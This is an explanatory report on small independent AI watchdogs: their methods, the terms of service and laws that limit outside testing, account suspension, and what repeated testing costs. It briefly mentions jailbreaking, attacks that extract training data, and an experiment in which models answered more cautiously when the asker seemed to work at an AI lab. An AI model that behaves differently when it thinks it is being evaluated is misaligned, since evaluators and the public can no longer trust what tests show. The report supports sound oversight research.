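# Independence, Access and Funding Problems of Small Independent AI Model Watchdogs

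## What is an AI model watchdog, and what does it need?

An AI model watchdog is an organisation outside the AI companies that tests models already in public use and publishes what it finds. Watchdogs check, for example, whether a chatbot repeats false news stories, which subjects it refuses to discuss, or whether it writes worse software than it did last month. Many are small, such as a few university researchers, a nonprofit, or a start-up that lists three people on its team page. The models they test are widely used. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. They argue that the public needs a continuous outside record of what these models tell people, but concede that such a record is expensive and may bring legal trouble. It is unclear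 whether small organisations can maintain one.

### Models, endpoints and chat products

AI model watchdogs mostly examine large language models, which are programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and respond to written requests, or prompts. A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can already use. Software developers reach it through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. Everyone else uses a chat product, such as the ChatGPT website or app, in which the company adds other components to the model. These include a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions placed before the user's text, and filters that block certain prompts or replies. Many chat products also search the web and use facts about the user saved from earlier conversations.

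An endpoint is one named model at one provider's API. The same model can be available at several endpoints and behave differently at each. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what nine AI developers and seven hosting services disclose about changes to their models. It notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Results from testing a model through Azure may therefore not hold for OpenAI's endpoint.

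The differences can be larger between an API and a chat product. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried the same harmful requests on ChatGPT through both routes. The API produced the harmful content in 62 percent of runs and the app in 38 percent. The researchers could not say whether the app's extra safeguards or a change of model explained the gap, because the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. They could test Meta AI only through its chat product, because Meta offered no public API at the time.

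A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The tester cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), system prompt or filters. Small watchdogs generally work with this kind of access.

### Who tests, and what each can see

An uninvited monitor is a watchdog that uses only the access any customer can get. It needs no agreement with the developer, chooses its own questions, and sees roughly what customers see. It cannot see unreleased models or the reasons for a change. If a chatbot suddenly refuses more questions about abortion, the monitor can identify when the change happened, but it cannot tell whether the company retrained the model, rewrote the system prompt or tightened a filter.

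An invited evaluator tests a model under an agreement with its developer. The agreement may give access to a model before its release, or to a version without the usual safeguards, and it normally sets conditions on what the evaluator may test and publish. An embedded evaluator places staff inside the company, where they can read internal test results and question employees. Krywko reports in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this kind of access in September 2026, comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

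Deeper access does not always show more accurately what customers get. Krywko also describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When that person seemed to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer. The effects were small on average, but they give some reason to want tests from ordinary accounts as well as tests by known evaluators.

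Besides watchdogs, government AI safety institutes and commercial leaderboards also test AI models. The institutes run their own evaluations and have published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Commercial leaderboards such as Arena (formerly LMArena) rank models by which answers users prefer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) warns of conflicts of interest wherever evaluators sell services to the companies they score.

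### Four watchdogs at work in 2026

AI Stupid Level is a start-up that tracks whether models get worse after release. It lists a team of three, including its founder, Ionut Adrian Visan. It ran its first test on 8 August 2025, and by late November 2026 it had logged more than 203,000 runs and was testing 28 models. According to its *AI drift detection*, it gives every model seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and its software grades the answers by running them. It also tests reasoning and tool use once a day and runs two short probes every hour to catch a sudden collapse in performance.

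The tracker compares each model with its own past using the Page-Hinkley test, a statistical method from industrial quality control. Answers vary from run to run, so one bad result means little. Each day, the software takes the median score, works out how far it lies below the model's running average, subtracts a small tolerance and adds the result to a running total. Random ups and downs roughly cancel out, but a lasting decline keeps pushing the total up. The software raises an alarm once the total has climbed far enough above its lowest point.

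On 8 November 2026 no such alarm was active for any of the 25 models then on the tracker's daily boards. The tracker has also made mistakes, and in September 2026 it retracted 492 reported incidents after finding a fault in its own measurement. That is a lot for a site that had listed 865 incidents by early August, according to AI Stupid Level's *Acquire AIStupidLevel.info*, a page on which the founder offered the operation for sale. The retracted incidents remain in the record with a flag.

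NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method. Analysts pick ten provably false claims that are circulating online. They put each claim to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot. They then mark each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

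NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28 percent in January 2026. These numbers don't reliably show whether chatbots are improving. NewsGuard uses claims that are current in the month of the test, so a change in the rate may partly reflect easier or harder claims, and the number of chatbots tested rose from ten to eleven. For a separate test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries at the top of search results warranted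 more caution.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studies how chatbots behave on large platforms. For one of its best-known projects, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), it did not need to send any prompts, because Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, answers requests in public. Researchers collected 50,000 posts that asked Grok for images in the last week of December 2025, along with 20,000 of the images it produced. People wore minimal clothing in 53 percent of the images, and most of those people were women. This method works only where a product's output appears in public.

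AI Watchman is a university project that records what AI models refuse to say. Its four-author paper, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), describes how the project gathered Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics and used software to ask models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat it. Encyclopaedia text contains little that should trigger a filter apart from its subject, so a refusal suggests something about how the model treats that subject. Refusals were rare, between 1.2 and 3.9 percent depending on the model. The system repeats its queries automatically and posts the results on a public website.

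### Why one test is not enough

A test before release examines one version of a model at one moment, and the developer usually summarises the results in a system card, the report that accompanies the release. The company keeps changing the product after that. It may retrain the model, compress it to save computing costs, rewrite the system prompt, adjust the filters, or send some prompts to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall call such changes silent updates when they affect users and the company does not disclose them. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" on its API for nineteen months, across ten documented releases.

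AI Watchman detected several shifts that no company had announced. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing noticeably more content about Israel. The following month, GPT-5 refused more content about abortion medication while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict it. Metaxa and Engler report that the refusal rate was back to normal a week later. A yearly or even quarterly audit would probably have missed that episode. The timing does not prove that OpenAI changed a policy, and the researchers offer it only as a lead to investigate further.

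If nobody asked a model a question in October, nobody can find out in December what it would have answered then, and chat products often discard the answers they gave. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that anyone who repeats one of its audits weeks later will probably get different results, because companies adjust their models and new reporting gives chatbots better sources to cite.

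Repeating tests also protects companies from outdated criticism. When AI Forensics examined Grok again in mid-January 2026, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10 percent, which suggests that X had added safeguards. AI Forensics also reported that Grok's own website and app could still generate far more explicit images than the version on X. The first study's findings about X were therefore out of date within two weeks, but a follow-up limited to X would have missed the remaining problem on Grok's website and app.

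A watchdog must also ask each question several times within a single round of testing, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests asking each question fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result. At twenty repeats, a weekly check on 400 topics comes to 416,000 queries a year for one model. Some trackers use far fewer repeats. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes a tiny tracker that by default asks each question twice and has three other AI models judge the answers. It uses easy questions that a model should never get wrong, so it can detect a breakdown but would likely miss a modest rise in refusals on one subject.

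### Five things a watchdog needs

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by three conditions: freedom to judge and publish without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution stable enough to keep operating. To meet them, a small watchdog needs permission to test, affordable queries, a model that doesn't change between tests, unconditional funding, and protection when it publishes.

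A watchdog needs permission to test a model because every customer accepts terms of service, which can restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers they examined restrict benchmarking. In most cases, they do so through clauses against competing products, which a company could interpret broadly enough to cover benchmarking. A watchdog also needs affordable queries because it usually pays the market price for every prompt, and the bill grows with each added model, language and repeat.

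A watchdog needs a stable object to test, which means being able to tell whether this week's endpoint serves the same model as last week's. Otherwise it may mistake an ordinary upgrade for a decline, or attribute a change in a filter to the model. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the developer's published safety tests. Behaviour can vary even at an endpoint that the provider considers unchanged, a problem that *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses.

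A watchdog needs funding that nobody can take away because of an unwelcome result. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but free credits from an AI provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. A watchdog also needs protection, especially after publication, when a company can close its account or sue. Metaxa and Engler expect some AI companies to try legal action, as some social media companies did, and want legislators to create a safe harbour, a legal shield for good-faith research. Governments can also be hostile, as NewsGuard's dispute with the US government shows.

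An AI company could meet several of these needs in a single agreement that grants permission, free queries and exact version information, and it could later withdraw all three at once. Larger evaluators have accepted similar agreements, which matter to the prospects of small watchdogs because they show how much independence an evaluator gives up in exchange for access and money.

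## Is an outsider allowed to test a company's model?

An outsider is usually allowed to test a company's model by sending it ordinary questions through its API. No general law in the United States or the European Union stops a paying customer from questioning a model and publishing the answers. The limits come mainly from the terms of service, which are much stricter about running scripts on a chat product or trying to bypass a model's safeguards. A company that objects to a test can close the watchdog's account without going to court.

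### API terms and chat-app terms

The large developers have separate contracts for their chat products and their APIs, and the two treat automation very differently. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual ChatGPT users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, prohibit them from using any method to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" (the model's replies). A script that types questions into ChatGPT every Monday and saves the answers breaks this rule. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit users from accessing the chatbot Claude through a bot or script, except with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission.

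API customers may automate their queries, since APIs are designed for automated use. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement bans data extraction only when it goes beyond what the service permits, and it gives customers ownership of the replies. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also give customers ownership of the replies. A watchdog must still respect rate limits, and OpenAI treats any attempt to bypass them as a breach.

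The choice of contract also affects whether test questions stay secret. Anthropic is not allowed to train models on what API customers send. It can train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and even then it can use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, which could include a watchdog's harshest tests. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) let the company use prompts and replies from the free tier to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the stricter rules for paying customers apply to the free tier too. Elsewhere, a watchdog that uses the free tier to save money may be giving away its test questions, and a later model could score better just because it was trained on them.

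### Copying, jailbreaking and publishing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit reverse engineering, which means working out the hidden parts of a product from the outside. Asking a model the same question every week is clearly not reverse engineering, but some watchdog methods are closer to it, such as getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Google also forbids attempts to extract or replicate any component of the service, including the model's weights.

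OpenAI and Google also bar customers from developing models that compete with theirs, and Anthropic bars any competing product or service. Abraham and Bucknall feared that companies could stretch such clauses to cover benchmarking. A more immediate problem is that the clauses restrict how watchdogs build the software that many of them use to sort thousands of replies into answers and refusals. A watchdog needs Anthropic's prior authorisation to train a sorting program on Claude's replies. OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain an exception for models that classify data, but only if the customer does not distribute them, so a watchdog could not give its sorter to other researchers who want to check the results.

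The strictest clauses are about bypassing safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers every route to Claude, including cloud resellers, bans intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails without prior authorisation. Its examples include jailbreaking, which means using special prompts to get a model to break its own rules. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. ConductAtlas also reproduces a clause in which Google bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". Both of OpenAI's contracts ban bypassing its safety measures. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 made an exception for people with the company's permission and for official red teams, the groups a company appoints to attack its own product.

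These clauses can prohibit legitimate testing. NewsGuard writes a third of its chatbot prompts as if it wanted to spread a false claim. Anthropic's policy prohibits creating misleading information about people, events, health or elections, and it lists "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing guardrails. Read literally, both rules would prohibit NewsGuard's method. However, Anthropic says that being blocked does not in itself indicate a violation, and it asks users to report biased or harmful replies. The company seems unlikely to treat ten such prompts as abuse, but a small watchdog has no promise that it won't.

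Some software licences ban published benchmarks outright. The AI companies' API terms contain no equally broad ban, but several narrower clauses could still cause trouble:

- Google offers API customers Gemini answers that draw on its search engine, but forbids them to analyse or "otherwise learn from" those answers. It allows limited storage for purposes such as improving how a customer's own app displays them. A study of how Gemini reports the news would need exactly the analysis that Google prohibits.
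- Under Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, cloud customers may test preview models but may not disclose the output to third parties. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, when customers use them on its enterprise platform.
- OpenAI's API agreement forbids each side to put the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission. The clause carries the heading "No Publicity" and is presumably about advertising. Read literally, it would stop a watchdog from naming OpenAI in a table of results.
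- Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A critical report could fit that description.

A company seems unlikely to enforce the OpenAI clause against a university. The Google search clause is more serious because it is specific and many people now get their news from such answers.

DeepSeek has been more permissive. In early 2025 its terms allowed users to train other models on its output, and it released the weights of its R1 model under a licence with almost no conditions. A watchdog can run such a model on its own or rented computers, without an account that the company could close. These tests show how the model behaves, but not what answers people get from DeepSeek's own app.

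### Why companies restrict testing

The companies have real reasons for these rules. A published jailbreak can help someone who wants instructions for a weapon. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation, which requires large numbers of scripted prompts. Privacy is a concern too. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop held that October, describes a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Carlini had worked on attacks that got a model to output personal information from its training data, and on others that stole parts of a commercial model.

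Carlini's work can support either side, because it shows both that the dangers are real and that companies learn about them from people who attack their models in good faith. The reasons for restricting outside testing have little force against a nonprofit that asks a chatbot weekly about abortion law or Taiwan. But a company sees only an account and a stream of prompts. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human review. An automated system may not be able to tell a disinformation audit from a disinformation campaign.

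### Losing the account

The usual penalty is suspension. OpenAI may suspend or delete a consumer account if it determines that the user broke its rules, or that the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. The user can appeal to its support team. API customers have somewhat more protection, because OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn them first and to restore access once they have fixed the problem. Anthropic may suspend an API customer if it reasonably believes the customer broke its rules. It may also end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, either side could end the contract only if the other committed a serious breach or went out of business.

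Both companies also state that they do not lose any rights by failing to enforce a rule. A watchdog that has run scripts on ChatGPT for two years without complaint from OpenAI has therefore not gained permission to continue.

Account suspension is a worse threat to a small watchdog than a lawsuit, mostly because it is so easy. To win a lawsuit, a company must pay lawyers, prove a breach and explain in public why it is pursuing a nonprofit. It can close an account immediately and at almost no cost, and the watchdog can never fill the resulting gap in its record.

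Anthropic forbids a banned watchdog to get round the ban with a new or existing account, and forbids anyone else to give it access. Its usage policy also covers customers of cloud providers, so buying Claude from a reseller would not solve the problem. Anthropic may also slow down an account without closing it, and a watchdog that measures speed or reliability could mistake this for a fault in the model.

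### The 2024 proposal for safe harbours

The best evidence of what happens to testers is more than two years old. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and collected the experiences of researchers who tested their models. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four of the companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had the most. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper who had shown that its software could reproduce copyrighted images. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and companies may also block their credit cards and email addresses.

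The researchers withheld the details of most other cases to protect people's anonymity, so it is impossible to say how common suspensions were. They also noted that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their evidence came from informal conversations with colleagues, and they acknowledged that it left out anyone the rules had already scared off, who may be the most important group. The people they did speak to described waiting to see what happened to others before starting, or picking milder subjects than the ones they thought most important.

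Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments, a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would also treat such testing as authorised under computer-crime law and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. Companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who counts as a researcher. Above all, Longpre and colleagues insisted that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their own policies at the time.

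One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, judged afterwards, so someone who breaks the law or ignores the reporting rules gets none, whatever they call themselves. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway. It works less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut off a suspicious account. If it wrongly suspends a watchdog and reverses the decision three weeks later, the watchdog still has a three-week gap in its data.

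The proposal also suits people who hunt for flaws better than those who monitor behaviour. Researchers would have to report a vulnerability promptly and would usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. That is sensible for a jailbreak, but if the same rule applied to a sudden rise in refusals to answer questions about an election, the public might not hear of it until after the vote.

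### What companies have adopted since

Before the paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear, and a nonprofit or start-up could not be sure that its work counted as academic. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. However, that brief relied on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what had changed.

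The companies have since added exceptions and application schemes, most of which leave the decision with the company. Google announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had added language allowing exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. Under the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google "may make exceptions", so a watchdog cannot know in advance whether it has one. Anthropic's verification programmes let cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards, but a group that studies political bias would fit neither category.

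Some companies also run researcher access programmes, which can give approved applicants free credits or deeper access to a model. Longpre and colleagues reported that applicants often heard nothing back, and that many believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI. These programmes can be useful to a watchdog, but a watchdog that joins one is then monitoring the company at its invitation.

Most large developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws and usually offer them some legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs these schemes for other firms, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it binds only the companies that adopt it. Neither Anthropic's usage policy of November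 2026 nor Google's Gemini API terms contain a general exemption for outside researchers.

### US law on the act of testing

If a company did take legal action, breach of contract would be its simplest claim. The sums at stake are usually small. Under OpenAI's API agreement, a customer who breaks the usage restrictions can owe compensation for indirect losses such as lost profits, but the total normally cannot exceed what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A watchdog that spends $6,000 a year would risk roughly $6,000 plus its own legal costs. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a company might well call a planned jailbreaking campaign wilful. Disputes go to private arbitration, so a watchdog that wins may not set a precedent for others.

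The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has, and it allows civil suits, generally where the victim's losses reach $5,000 within a year. For a long time it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime under the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake job-seeker profiles to check whether recruitment sites discriminated. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. concluded that violating a site's terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act, but other courts do not have to follow that decision.

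The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer was paid to look up a licence plate in a police database, which he was entitled to use but not for that purpose. The Court held that he did not break the Act, because people exceed their access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their reason for being there. This helps watchdogs a good deal, since a paying customer is clearly entitled to send prompts. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so.

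Two cases from the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, show the remaining legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that breaking terms of use was not enough for liability, but that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. A watchdog that opens a new account after a ban would be in a similar position. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court found that collecting public web pages probably did not violate the Act, but LinkedIn later won on breach of contract. Chatbots usually require an account, so a watchdog could not rely on the court's finding about public pages.

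In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy defines such research as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. A chatbot's biased answers about immigration are not a security flaw in the ordinary sense, so it is doubtful that the policy covers the typical watchdog. The policy also does not prevent private lawsuits. At the Stanford workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, argued that the law should explicitly protect research on bias, discrimination and other harmful output.

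Copyright law complicates testing further. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already protects security research. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover trustworthiness more broadly. The Librarian refused in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, such as through account bans, rather than from Section 1201.

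The Copyright Office refused the exemption but did not declare this research illegal, and its reasoning suggests that much of the research never involves Section 1201. Still, researchers did not get the certainty they wanted, and the next round of exemptions is not due until 2027. Companies may also accuse testers of hacking, as OpenAI did when *The New York Times* sued it over copyright. OpenAI made the allegation about the newspaper's tests of its model as part of its argument for dismissing the suit, not to claim damages, but a three-person start-up would probably still find it alarming.

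### How Ireland compares

European customers of Anthropic's API sign a contract with its Irish company under Irish law, and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin. Ireland's 2017 computer-crime law makes it an offence to access an information system by infringing a security measure "without lawful authority or reasonable excuse". Ordinary prompts from a valid account don't infringe a security measure. A jailbreak is harder to classify, but a tester could argue that public-interest research is a reasonable excuse.

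EU law also limits what a contract can forbid. Under the Software Directive, which Ireland has adopted, anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while using it normally, and a contract term that takes this right away is void. It is uncertain whether the right covers API customers, who never receive a copy of the model and only send messages to someone else's computer. In practice, European watchdogs face the same account rules as American ones. OpenAI's terms for European users, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, contain the same bans on automated extraction, bypassing safeguards and reverse engineering as the American version. OpenAI makes an exception only to the reverse-engineering ban, for cases where the law does not allow that ban.

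### An example: 2,000 prompts a week

Suppose a nonprofit tracks how chatbots answer 100 political questions. It asks each question 20 times a week, so it sends each company 2,000 prompts a week. There are no public figures on how often companies suspend researchers, so the likelihoods below are estimates based on the contracts, the known suspensions and the court cases.

| What the nonprofit does | Rules it touches | Suspension | Legal action |
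|---|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary questions by script through the API | Rate limits | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Asks for false or harmful content through the API | Usage policies, bans on bypassing safeguards | Possible | Unlikely |
| Types questions into the chat app by hand | Usage caps | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Sends the same questions by script through the chat app | Bans on automated access and extraction | Likely if the company notices | Unlikely |
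| Opens a new account after a ban | Bans on evasion, possibly computer-crime law | Very likely | Possible |

The nonprofit is an ordinary, rather small API customer. It should use one account in its own name and describe the project honestly. Anthropic may ask API customers to verify who they are and what they are doing, and an honest description is the nonprofit's best protection. If it adds prompts that ask for propaganda, it would be wise to get Anthropic's written permission first. A refusal would still be informative, and the nonprofit could publish it.

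The rules hinder outside testers most when they test the chat app. API results may not hold for the app, as Steel and colleagues found. But using a script to send 2,000 prompts through the app breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, even if the questions are harmless. The companies could also spot the script fairly easily, since few people ask the same question 20 times.

Companies do act against unofficial software on consumer accounts. According to AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*, Anthropic began in January 2026 to block outside tools disguised as its own coding program. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes users who said they had lost their accounts, although Anthropic replied that it would not cancel any over the issue. Those users wanted cheaper access to Claude and were not researchers, but such blocks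 could stop a watchdog's script just as easily.

The nonprofit could instead type its questions by hand. At one minute each, 2,000 prompts would take about 33 hours a week for each chatbot, close to a full-time job. A more realistic plan is to run the full set through the API and check a small sample in the app by hand. Asking ten questions five times each would take less than an hour. That sample is enough to reveal a large difference between the app and the API, but not a shift of a few percentage points in how often the app refuses to answer.

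## What does regular testing cost, and which models can be reached?

Asking eight models the same 500 questions every week, five times each, costs about $8,000 to $31,000 a year in API fees at early December 2026 prices. A funded nonprofit can afford that, but most volunteers can't. Paying people to check the answers usually costs more than the queries. Some of the most capable models are not sold to ordinary customers.

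### How providers charge

API providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input (the question) and output (the answer). OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a quarter of that for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for that model as for Astra. A 200-token question with a 700-token answer (around 500 words) costs about 3 cents on either flagship. The answer accounts for about 95 percent of this, so shortening the questions saves a watchdog almost nothing. Asking for shorter answers would save more, but the watchdog would no longer be testing what ordinary users receive.

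Many models also reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning as output even when the customer never sees it. OpenAI's page for its previous flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels of reasoning effort but no way to turn reasoning off. If the reasoning adds 2,000 tokens to a 700-token answer, the answer costs nearly four times as much.

OpenAI also charges for web searches, at $10 per 1,000 searches plus the usual token price for the text each search finds. For two older, small models, it bills a fixed 8,000 tokens per search. If a search with Astra found that much text, it would add about 7 cents to a 3-cent answer. A watchdog that studies current news therefore pays much more than one that asks models to repeat encyclopaedia text.

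OpenAI and Google both offer batch processing at half price to customers who can wait for their answers. This suits a weekly survey but not a test during a breaking news event.

Prices also change quickly. CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* lists an introductory price of $2 and $10 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which doubles on 1 December 2026. Google Cloud will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. But Astra and Fable 5.2 are each a fifth cheaper than the models they replaced. A watchdog with a one-year grant has to guess what its queries will cost by the end of the grant.

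### A budget for a weekly test

Suppose a watchdog puts 500 questions to eight models every week and asks each question five times. It would collect 20,000 answers a week, or 1.04 million a year. At 200 input and 700 output tokens per answer, it would use 208 million input tokens and 728 million output tokens a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) assumes prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a model that was then widely used. At those prices, the watchdog would pay $624 for input and $8,736 for output, or $9,360 a year.

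The table shows the yearly cost of testing one model at current standard prices, without hidden reasoning or web searches.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 130,000 answers a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $3,848 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3,848 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $1,924 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $962 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $361 |
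| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $48 |

Testing eight models at Astra's price would cost $30,784 a year, and eight at Sol's price $7,696. A more realistic selection of Astra, Fable 5.2, Argon and five models at Sol's price would cost $14,430, or half that if every provider gave a batch discount. Hidden reasoning could easily undo the saving, since with 2,000 extra tokens per answer, Astra alone would cost more than $14,000 a year.

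Some projects have stopped over much smaller sums. DailyBench, created by the developer Jacob Phillips in 2025, tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a set of standard benchmark questions. Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The total was about $200, and a full year would have cost $1,825. A university department could easily afford that, but it is a lot for one person to spend on running a public service.

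DailyBench also shows that a small budget limits what testing can detect. Each test of one model cost about 25 cents. At $3 and $12 per million tokens, that pays for fewer than 30 answers of the length assumed above. Multiple-choice answers are much shorter, so each test may have included more of them, but anything except a large decline would still have been hard to detect.

### How many answers are enough?

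The number of answers a watchdog needs depends mostly on the size of the change it wants to detect. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5 percent of its answers, and the watchdog wants to notice if the rate rises to 8 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of answers needed in each round:

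n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm risk and detection chance. The middle part measures how much the two rates would vary by luck. The last part is the square of the change, which makes small changes very expensive to detect. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent takes more than 8,000 answers a round. On Astra, a round of 1,060 answers costs about $31, and a round of 8,000 costs about $240.

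The example budget provides 2,500 answers per model each week, which is enough to detect the larger rise across the whole set of questions but not within each subject. If the watchdog divides its 500 questions evenly among ten subjects, it gets only 250 answers on each. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but a model may fail on the same few questions every time. Asking one question about vaccines five times therefore reveals less than asking five different ones.

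Regular testing also produces false alarms. A watchdog that compares each of eight models with its previous week's results makes about 400 comparisons a year. If each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the watchdog should expect about 20 a year even if no model changes. Cutting that chance to 0.1 percent would reduce false alarms to fewer than one a year, but the watchdog would then need about 2,300 answers a round to detect the same rise. Repeating the test before publishing any alarming result would cost less.

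### Rate limits, spending caps and identity checks

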